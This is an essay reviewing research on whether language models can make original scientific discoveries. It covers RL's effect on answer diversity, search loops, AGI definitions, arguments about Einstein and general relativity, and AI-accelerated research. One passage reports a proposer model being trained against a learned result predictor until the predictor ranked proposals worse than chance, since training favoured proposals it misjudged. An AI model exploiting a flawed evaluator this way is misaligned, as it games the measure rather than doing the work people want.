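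Rediscovering an old theory wouldn't guarantee that a system could find the next great one. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) considers a system that rediscovers old theories, or finds simple laws in artificial worlds, but makes no comparable advance in real physics. The reason might be that the remaining theories are too complicated or too hard to test, rather than that the system isn't creative enough.

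### Discoveries made after training

Researchers can instead test current models on discoveries that people made after the models' training ended. This lets them use the strongest models, with all their post-training, and gives those models the same background knowledge as the scientists who made the discoveries. The study that measured hints in bits took this approach.

This approach has its own contamination problem. Luo and colleagues note that a model's stated cutoff can differ from its effective one, and that a new result may have appeared in talks or drafts months before publication. The tests also quickly become outdated. When Epoch AI asked models to match a recent training method, two newer models had probably already learned about it. Researchers can instead use unpublished answers, as Anthropic says mathematicians did in early 2026 to build a "genuinely held-out test".

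Recent discoveries are also harder to choose as tests. General relativity is widely recognized as important, but nobody can yet say which papers from 2026 will still seem important in a century. Most will be ordinary advances, so a model that reproduces them may be a competent researcher without being capable of anything like Einstein's work.

Open problems avoid contamination because nobody has written down the answer. OpenAI's model couldn't have recalled a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, for example. Benrimoh and colleagues propose open problems as a second stage, for systems that have already rediscovered something known. But failure on an open problem is even harder to interpret than failure on the 1911 test, because we know at least one person succeeded at that.

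## What in training and search helps or hinders original ideas?

A model that has read everything it needs for a discovery may still fail to make it. Likely reasons include how companies train models and how programs search through the models' output.

### Choosing the punchline first

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that next-token prediction is a short-sighted way to learn the kind of planning behind a joke like "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The joke's writer probably thought of "sneakers" first and then looked for two things that lead to it, spies and shoes, although the word comes last.

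They tested the argument on toy tasks. In one, Sibling Discovery, an invented family tree has five parents with 500 children each. Every training example names two children of the same parent and then the parent. The model never sees the tree itself, and it has to produce new examples of the same kind. Its score is

$$\frac{\text{different valid examples that were not in the training data}}{\text{all samples}}$$

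for 1,024 samples. The natural method is to choose a parent $P$ and then two of its children, $a$ and $b$. A next-token predictor has to work in the written order instead:

$$p(P)\,p(a\mid P)\,p(b\mid P)\qquad\text{or}\qquad p(a)\,p(b\mid a)\,p(P\mid a,b)$$

Both products give the same probabilities, so next-token prediction can in principle solve the task perfectly. But the natural method requires learning only 2,500 parent-child links, while predicting in the written order requires learning which of about 1.25 million ordered pairs of children are siblings. The 50,000 training examples include each link about 40 times but only about 4% of the pairs.

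The natural method is to choose a parent first and then two of its children, but training doesn't push the model to learn this. The parent is the last token, so the model can easily predict it by looking up which parent the two siblings share.

One remedy is to train the model to predict all three names at once, without seeing the earlier ones. When Nagarajan and colleagues added this to the training of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, its scores on this task and a similar one rose nearly fivefold. The model trained only to predict the next token mostly repeated its training examples.

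Nagarajan and colleagues' other remedy, seed-conditioning, puts a string of random letters in front of each training example. At test time, new random letters produce varied answers even if the model always picks its most probable token. The researchers don't know why this works, but they suggest that the letters may let the model settle on one idea at the start instead of having to process many possible ideas at every token.

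A further experiment supports only part of their explanation. Putting the parent first in the training examples helped the next-token model, as they predicted, but that model still scored far below the one that predicted several tokens at once, so something besides the order must matter. Predicting several tokens at once helped much smaller models little or not at all, and it made the larger models' summaries of news articles only slightly more varied.

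A reasoning model can also get around the problem by listing possible punchlines before it writes the joke. Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that writing out candidates one by one can cover a large space of ideas. Still, OpenAI's summary of how its model disproved the unit distance conjecture describes it trying one construction after another, so the method can evidently lead to original results.

### Why so many answers are the same

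Post-training can make a model's answers more alike even if nobody wants that. In a common form of reinforcement learning, training rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The ideal result is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the old probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a model compares time to a river 60% of the time and to a thief 40% of the time, and that raters score the river 0.2 higher. With $\beta=0.1$, the river's share rises to 92%. A slight preference among raters has nearly eliminated the alternative.

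The best-known measurements of how similar language models' answers are come from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a page about success. Jiang and colleagues say the causes of the similarity between models are unclear but might include shared data and training on other models' output.

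*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers exaggerate the problem. The original study used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline. Those have a similarity of about 0.11, so any two answers on the same topic look alike by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas in response to the same request typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller than it first appeared.

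Nobody knows whether people would give more original answers. Of the answers Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river, a comparison people have made since ancient times. The researchers tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Better prompts also helped. The most effective ones, such as one asking the model to be a poet known for startling imagery, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

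Scale alone doesn't seem to produce more variety. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) sampled ten possible next steps at each point in a solution, grouped them by meaning and measured how evenly the probability was spread across the groups. The evenness stayed the same or fell in larger and newer models from the Llama and Vicuna families. Tan and colleagues suggest that training for correctness may be responsible, though these models are now old.

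### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Sameness matters for discovery because a program that samples 1,000 answers gains little if they all contain the same idea. The effect of reinforcement learning on rare answers is therefore the subject of a long dispute. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

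$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A solution with a 0.1% chance of appearing in one try has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 tries, because $1-0.999^{1000}\approx0.63$.

Training can improve one end of this curve and damage the other. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Problem A, one try | Problem B, one try | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 82% |
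| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more reliable, but it has lost the ability to solve B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with a few attempts, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because Yue and colleagues found correct reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest school problems that a base model solved. They concluded that training makes existing lines of reasoning more frequent without adding new ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in Qwen3-14B, where the success rate with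 one attempt rose by 2.1 points and the rate with 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason for the limit. Training can reinforce only answers that the model produces, so the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. If its chance of success is one in 1,000 and it makes eight attempts per problem, more than 99% of these groups of eight contain no success. The paper proposes a curriculum that orders training so that the abilities a model learns on easier problems help it solve harder ones.

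The clearest evidence for new abilities comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They trained a small network from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, so they knew everything it had seen. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The network then had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and was rewarded only if that letter was right. The harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the token limit.

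Before reinforcement learning, the network solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", and it reused these combinations on other problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained copies of the network only to imitate their own successful attempts. These copies improved faster at first but then stalled and picked up many invalid shortcuts. Reinforcement learning also used the failed attempts, which helped the network suppress such shortcuts.

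A solution that never appeared in 1,024 attempts could still have had a probability as high as 0.3%. But at that rate, 16 attempts would have produced a solution less than 5% of the time, so for practical purposes the ability was new. The ability also depended on pretraining. Networks that had seen the rules equally often, but less often one after another, were much worse at learning to combine them.

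Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, using the task of simplifying logical circuits. The trained model solved 57 of 160 over-length problems within 16 attempts, while the original model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. In seven of nine circuits, the trained model also applied a simplification that it had neither seen nor needed in training.

Evidence from agents is more mixed. According to *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 64 attempts at questions where one search depends on the result of another. The trained agent solved 81 of 100 and the base model 77. Five questions were solved only by the trained agent and one only by the base model, a difference that chance would produce fairly often.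 Both solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems, but the training contained no mathematics, so this result is little evidence for either side of the dispute.

*Steepest Paths First* (Lin, Fang and Yan, November 2026) attributes about 60% of a Qwen model's improvement from 40 steps of reinforcement learning to parameter changes that released habits the model already had. The rest came from more scattered changes, which also helped the model recover from mistakes. To find one such habit, the researchers used the 0.6-billion-parameter model's ordinary outputs, without any correct answers, to choose a direction in which to shift its parameters. The shift made its reasoning 4.2 times as long and raised its mathematics accuracy by 13.8 points, so the model therefore already had a useful habit that it seldom used. However, they took the size of the shift from a copy trained with reinforcement learning.

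The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Reinforcement learning often makes rare answers frequent, and it can also combine familiar steps into new procedures. The first effect can matter greatly even without the second. If a proof would appear only once in $10^{20}$ attempts, nobody will ever see it, but training that raises its chance to one in 1,000 makes it practical to find.

### Propose, check and select

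A program can also search for rare ideas without changing the model. In 2023 Google DeepMind described FunSearch, in which a language model proposed short programs, an automatic test scored them, and the system put the best ones into later prompts for the model to improve. In a type of eight-dimensional geometry, it found a set of 512 points with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496. Its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, used stronger models and could edit much longer programs. Among other results, it found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969.

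Keeping partial successes makes such a loop powerful. Suppose a discovery needs ten changes, each with a 1% chance of coming up in any one attempt. The chance of getting all ten at once is one in $10^{20}$. If the system can recognise and keep each change as it appears, it needs about 300 attempts on average. But this works only if every change improves the score. If nine of them look useless until the last one arrives, the loop will discard them.

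An unfinished proof seldom has a useful score, so the systems behind the 2026 proofs needed another way to decide which attempts to continue. The mathematician Pagel (2026) compares them to a research team in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* The systems choose an approach, divide the problem into smaller statements and look for a proof of each. Several attempts may run at once, while supervising agents compare them and stop those that are making no progress. A mathematician sets the question and guides the work. This description fits the largest projects best, since most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

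In fields where testing ideas is slow, a model can predict the results instead, but training another model on those predictions is risky. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, wanted to train a model to propose better ways of building language models. Testing the 25,600 proposals that such training might need would take more than a million GPU-hours, so they used another language model to predict the results. When this predictor had only a fixed set of past experiments to learn from, it eventually ranked proposals worse than chance, because training had favoured proposals that it misjudged.

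Lin and colleagues fixed this by regularly testing some of the predictor's highest-rated proposals and giving it the results. The trained proposer's ideas then improved conventional language models 2.6 times as much on average as GPT-6-sol's did, but 39% of the trained proposer's ideas still made the model worse.

### Who had the idea?

If a loop produces a discovery, the originality might come from the model, the loop or the checker. The checker can contribute only a limited amount, because choosing one answer from a million supplies at most 20 bits of information, far less than a five-page proof contains. The proof checker Lean has existed since 2013, but it doesn't prove famous theorems without good proofs to check.

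A search loop contributes more when it selects many times. FunSearch's model was weak by current standards and most of its proposals were useless, so much of the credit for its record belongs to the scoring and selection. In the unit distance disproof, by contrast, the model's own final answer contained the whole argument. A fair way to divide the credit is to measure how often the same model produces the idea without the loop. This is hard to estimate for most of the 2026 results because companies rarely publish the number of failed attempts.

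A model can be original even if it needs a checker. Mathematicians also discard most of their ideas and rely on colleagues to find errors in the rest. The resulting proof is just as new whether the selection happens inside one system or between several, though the difference matters for assigning credit.

### Thinking when nobody has asked

A mathematician who gives up on a problem may solve it months later after reading something relevant. A language model normally can't do this, because its parameters stay fixed and it does nothing between requests. Saved notes help only if the model recognised at the time what was worth writing down.

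In the 2025 essay *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen proposed a background process to fill this gap. A program would repeatedly pick two concepts from a model's memory and ask the model for an unexpected connection between them. Another model would judge the result, and the program would add the good ideas to the memory, where they could combine with others. Branwen expected most of this computation to be wasted and called it a "daydreaming tax".

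Judging the ideas would be a bigger problem than the cost. A memory of 10,000 concepts contains about 50 million pairs. If one pair in a million leads to a valuable idea, there are 50 to find. A judge that wrongly approves 0.1% of the bad ideas would also let through about 50,000 bad ones. Current models are much worse judges than that, since their ratings of research ideas agree only weakly with scientists' ratings.

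Researchers have tried parts of the proposal. Artiles and colleagues' search for neglected research ideas, like the proposal, combined familiar pieces and filtered the results with trained models, but it covered one field and didn't feed its discoveries back. In 2025, another group let models think about a text before anyone had asked a question about it, which reduced the computation they needed to answer later. The group called this sleep-time compute, but the models still had an assigned subject to think about. The system that learned to improve language models did retain what it learned from its experiments, both in its records and in the proposer's parameters, but only for that one kind of task.

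The 2026 proofs suggest that a model given a problem can have original ideas without daydreaming. Claude was already working on the invariant subspace problem when it read the construction it adapted. Daydreaming would matter more for noticing that a construction could solve a problem nobody had asked about.

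## Is either ability a missing ingredient for general intelligence?

Most people never notice an important problem that nobody has posed before, and we still call them intelligent. Whether an AI system needs that kind of creativity, or a coherent world model, depends on how we define general intelligence.

### What counts as general

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, CEO of the chip company NVIDIA, announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them defined AGI or gave a test for it.

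OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, uses "minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can. Hassabis has a more demanding definition. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and proposes the Einstein test to check for it.

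A system without transformational creativity fails Hassabis's standard almost by definition, because the range of human ability includes Einstein's. Minimal AGI doesn't require this creativity, since most people never change the rules of a field, but it does require an ordinary understanding of objects and spaces. Trouble counting mugs in a picture is therefore a bigger obstacle to minimal AGI than being unable to develop new physics. OpenAI's definition mostly concerns jobs in which people apply existing knowledge, though research is also valuable work.

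Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, quoted in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, sets the bar lower still. He separates how general a system is from how good it is: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. He thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they were general even though they were barely articulate. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, disagrees. He finds that GPT-6 Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. But a machine that could do everything a researcher can do, only faster, would easily count as minimal AGI.

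### Could a language model have invented general relativity?

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, connects the two abilities. He argues that language models can't make great discoveries because they lack a model of the physical world. His case study is general relativity, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Einstein did not infer the theory from accumulated data, which would have been induction.
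2. He did not deduce it either, because deduction starts from axioms and he had to find the axioms.
3. He therefore needed abduction, a leap to a hypothesis that would explain something surprising.
4. He made this leap by simulating a physical experience in his imagination.
5. Language models have no physical experience to simulate, so they can't make the leap.

On the data, Zahavy is largely right. Newton's law faced no crisis in 1907. Its best-known failure was the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times in a century, so the error per orbit is

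$$\frac{43''}{415}\approx0.1''$$

or less than a ten-millionth of a full turn. A system trained to reduce its average prediction error would have gained almost nothing by replacing Newton's law.

But scientists take even small anomalies seriously. Asaph Hall had already proposed changing Newton's exponent to fit Mercury. Einstein wrote to a friend in 1907 that he hoped to explain the planet's orbit, and in 1913 he and Michele Besso worked out what his draft theory predicted for it. They got 18 arcseconds instead of 43. Zahavy himself lists Mercury among the reasons Einstein gave up that draft in 1915. Einstein also had to explain why all bodies fall at the same rate, which Loránd Eötvös had shown to about one part in a billion. Einstein had more evidence to work with than the argument suggests, even though he wasn't fitting a curve to data.

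### The two lost years

Zahavy concedes that a modern language model could plausibly deduce general relativity from Einstein's principles. He also thinks a model could have spotted the conflict that prompted Einstein's work, between Newton's theory of gravity acting at a distance and the newer theories of electromagnetic fields.

Einstein spent much of the period between 1907 and 1915 on work of this sort. In 1912 and 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann found a nearly correct expression for the curvature of spacetime, but dropped it because they believed it didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. They had made a wrong assumption about weak, unchanging fields, which delayed them by two years. A system that rechecked the derivation under different assumptions might well have caught the mistake.

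The mathematical results of 2026 support this concession and go beyond it. No rule of logic leads from the unit distance problem to an infinite tower of number fields, so the model had to propose that construction before it could prove anything about it. Zahavy says that mathematics also needs the abductive leap, with the mind exploring an abstract landscape instead of a physical one. If he is right, a language model made such a leap within four months of his paper.

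### Two kinds of abduction

Zahavy takes his definition of abduction from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Given a rule and a surprising result, one infers the case that would explain the result. For example, a doctor who knows that measles causes a certain rash infers measles on seeing the rash, and language models routinely make inferences of this kind.

Einstein's equivalence principle, which says that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small closed room, was a new rule. Zahavy's definition also allows for new rules, but only in a parenthesis, and much of the disagreement about his paper could come from that parenthesis. A model may be excellent at diagnosis and still be very bad at inventing principles.

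Zahavy thinks the ARC puzzles test for the logical leap behind Einstein's work, but not for the physical experience behind it. They give a solver two to five examples of a hidden rule, which he considers too few for induction, and no instructions from which to deduce it. GPT-6 Astra, in its best set-up, has since got an almost perfect score on the newer ARC-AGI-3 games, which also hide the goal. So by the test Zahavy chose, the logical leap is no longer missing. He could still reply that people designed these games, and that the rules need only concepts people already had.

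### What the man in the box would see

That leaves physical experience, which is the most original part of the argument and also, I think it is fair to say, the least secure. Einstein's "happiest thought" was that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. He later pictured a physicist in a box that something pulls through empty space with a steady acceleration $a$. If the physicist lets go of an object at height $h$, the floor comes up to meet it after a time

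$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2h}{a}}$$

In a box at rest on Earth, the object falls to the floor in

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}\cdot\frac{m_i}{m_g}}$$

where $g$ is the strength of gravity, $m_i$ is the object's inertial mass (how much it resists a push) and $m_g$ is its gravitational mass (how strongly gravity pulls it). With $a=g$, the two times agree for every object only if the two masses are always equal, which is what Eötvös had measured.

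So Newton's physics and a few lines of algebra are enough to work out what the physicist would see. A language model can do this algebra, or write a program that simulates the box and cuts the cable. Einstein's contribution was to treat the match as a law of nature instead of a coincidence, and to rebuild the theory of gravity around it. Physical experience, such as the sensation of falling, may have been necessary for this idea, but it can't explain why Einstein had it and other physicists in 1907 didn't, since they had bodies too and many had been in a lift.

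Einstein's own testimony supports Zahavy, since he said that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking. But he was describing his own mind from memory, and the idea came to him while he was writing a review article on relativity. His doubts about privileged points of view also owed a lot to reading Ernst Mach. *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?* (2025) encodes some of Einstein's style and taste as explicit rules, without any sensation. However, people who already knew Einstein's conclusions chose those rules, so the exercise can't show that a system would have found them for itself.

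It is also less clear than it was in January that language models lack a usable simulation. Zahavy cites the experiment in which a network predicted orbits without learning the law of force, but that was a small network trained from scratch. He distinguishes video generators, which show an apple falling because apples in videos usually fall, from systems such as DeepMind's Genie, which generate a scene that responds to the user's actions. He thinks a discoverer must be able to intervene, and so needs the second kind. GPT-6 Astra did something similar in code when it wrote a simulation of a maze game and corrected it to match what happened in the game.

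A better world model would probably help a system discard bad physical hypotheses. But Lorentz and Michelson had excellent models of the physical world, and both kept believing in the ether. Zahavy is right that no AI system has yet proposed a principle comparable to Einstein's, but he doesn't show that a missing world model is the reason.

### Good students

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks language models instead lack the ability to doubt what they have learned. In *The Einstein AI model*, he says a discoverer has to ask what would follow if all the textbooks were wrong. He describes himself as a straight-A student who became a mediocre researcher. He could predict exam questions, but he found it very hard to doubt what he had learned. He thinks companies are creating "a country of yes-men on servers" by training language models to be the same kind of student,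 because the tests they use have answers that somebody already knows.

Wolf's historical examples are weaker than his main point. Copernicus knew that some ancient Greeks had proposed a moving Earth, so he was not contradicting everything he had read. Einstein failed his university's entrance exam, but he was 16, about two years younger than most candidates, and he did very well in mathematics and physics. Wolf also says that biologists had known CRISPR as a bacterial immune system for 25 years before anyone thought of using it to edit genes. They had known about the DNA sequences that long, but they confirmed the immune function only in 2007, five years before the famous paper on using CRISPR to cut DNA. Asking the right question may depend more on having the latest facts, and less on rebelliousness, than Wolf supposes.

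Wolf wrote in 2025 that language models had not produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. The unit distance disproof has since done so. Wolf had already predicted, though, that AI would soon produce very elegant proofs, and said that they wouldn't count against his argument. Fortune (2025) reports that he drew a comparison with the board game Go, and considers inventing the game a bigger challenge than mastering it. In mathematics, he would want a connection between fields that opens a new area of research, and it is too early to say whether any of the 2026 results will do that.

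Some evidence suggests that models conform to expectations. They very rarely propose that an expected effect is absent, even when the human scientists did. But OpenAI's model disproved a conjecture that Erdős and almost everyone after him had believed. Training against a proof checker rewards correct answers whether or not anyone expected them, so it gives models less incentive to conform than training on people's approval does. In both cases, a person still supplies the question.

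### Is AI moving away from theory?

In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Michael Shalyt and colleagues say that human physics progressed in three stages. First, ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating patterns. Then Kepler found formulas that fitted the data, and later Newton and Einstein found principles from which such formulas follow. They argue that AI has moved in the opposite direction. Early programs such as BACON searched for explicit formulas, while well-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold for protein shapes and GraphCast for weather, predict very well but offer no theory.

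They also sort discoveries into three categories: new solutions or capabilities, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. They find AI examples of the first two but none of the third. They attribute this to the difficulty of judging which new ideas are worth years of effort, rather than to a lack of creativity, because novel ideas are easy to find in a large enough search space. Scientists seldom write down how they make that judgment, so models have little to learn from.

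The trend is weak evidence about what AI can do, and Shalyt and colleagues acknowledge that it reflects human incentives and practical choices. People built GraphCast, which isn't a language model, to forecast the weather, and forecasting doesn't require a new principle. Shalyt and colleagues also worried in July that AI might never propose a serious contender for a theory of quantum gravity. By the end of November, a physicist had posted a candidate theory that he developed with GPT-6 Astra's help, though critics doubt that it is serious, and he probably chose the direction himself.

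Their point about judgement is much better supported. The agents that attempted open-ended research dropped ambitious ideas after one poor result on a toy dataset. Shalyt and colleagues want systems that can hold on to an unpopular idea for a long time, as Einstein did for a decade, while gathering evidence for or against it. They also hope a world model would give a system something like physical intuition. A network that had to predict both the paths of planets and the bending of starlight from one internal description might have to learn Einstein's theory. But the orbit network's failure suggests that it might instead learn a separate set of shortcuts for each.

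### Research that speeds up anyway

Predicting how much AI will change science may not require settling any of this. Most scientific work is exploratory, by Boden's account, and abilities can be useful long before they are complete. AI research is the best-studied case. Staff from METR, an independent evaluator, worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their conclusions. METR thinks Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or three times. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

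Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate drops to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

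The 80% figure is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

$$\text{rate of progress}\propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is the computing power available for experiments. Suppose that AI doubles $L$, and that the company doubles $C$ so that its more productive researchers have something to run their ideas on. Progress then doubles. The extra labour on its own would have raised it by only 46%, since $2^{0.55}\approx1.46$. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half.

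Even half would be a lot for systems that have patchy world models and haven't discovered any new principle. It also weakens the idea that a missing ingredient is a permanent barrier, because these systems are helping people build their successors. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, less than a year away.

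Such an extrapolation assumes that no slow part of the work gets in the way. Suppose that 80% of research consists of tasks whose results a program can check, that AI makes those tasks ten times faster, and that the rest takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{0.2+0.8/10}\approx3.6$$

and it can never exceed five, however fast the checkable part becomes. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, according to Lorica, but evidence that comes mostly from checkable tasks is a poor place to look for this one.

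Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They have decent evidence of a gap, since expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. It is less certain that the gap is growing. Scores on checkable tasks have risen sharply, but a single round of rejected papers can't show whether AI is getting better at open-ended research slowly, quickly or not at all. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which should help. If open-ended work turns out to be the slow fifth in the example above, judgement about ideas would matter a great deal for the pace of progress, even under definitions of AGI that don't mention it.

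### Other candidates

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would reason better than people do after reading far less than they have. Language models fall far short of this standard because they train on much of the internet. People can't meet it either, since it requires outperforming people, which makes it an odd condition for human-level intelligence. Learning from little data would still be very valuable where data is scarce, as it is for robots.

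Reliability is a stronger candidate for the missing ingredient, at least under OpenAI's definition. A job with 100 steps has a 63% chance of going wrong somewhere if each step has a 99% chance of success and nobody corrects the mistakes. AGI Society lists OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. The two tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but the scores suggest that the model's main weakness is not in solving hard problems, and an employer would be more concerned by the OSWorld score.

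But reliability isn't entirely separate from having a world model. If the system in the 100-step job notices and repairs nine out of ten of its own mistakes, its chance of finishing correctly rises from 37% to about 90%. To notice a mistake, it needs some expectation of what should have happened, which a good world model can provide. The network that learned Manhattan from shortest paths gave almost perfect directions until something forced it off its route.

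Lasting learning from experience, which Richard Sutton considers essential, may be the most serious rival to these two abilities as the missing ingredient. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra did badly on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept only its own notes, and almost perfectly when it also kept its hidden reasoning. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so most of its apparent inability to work out new rules was a failure to retain what it had already worked out. However, this result concerns memory within a single game, while a job requires memory that lasts for months.

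Human cases suggest that the ability to form lasting memories matters more for work than for scores on intelligence tests. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. He still scored above average on an intelligence test, but he could not live independently. A language model with fixed parameters has a somewhat similar limitation, but it can read its old notes much faster than he could.

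Memory is also relevant to the kind of discovery that Zahavy and Wolf care about. Einstein took eight years to get from the falling man to the finished equations, and he spent two of them on the wrong track. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis also lasted months, but Levent Alpöge guided it from one attempt to the next.
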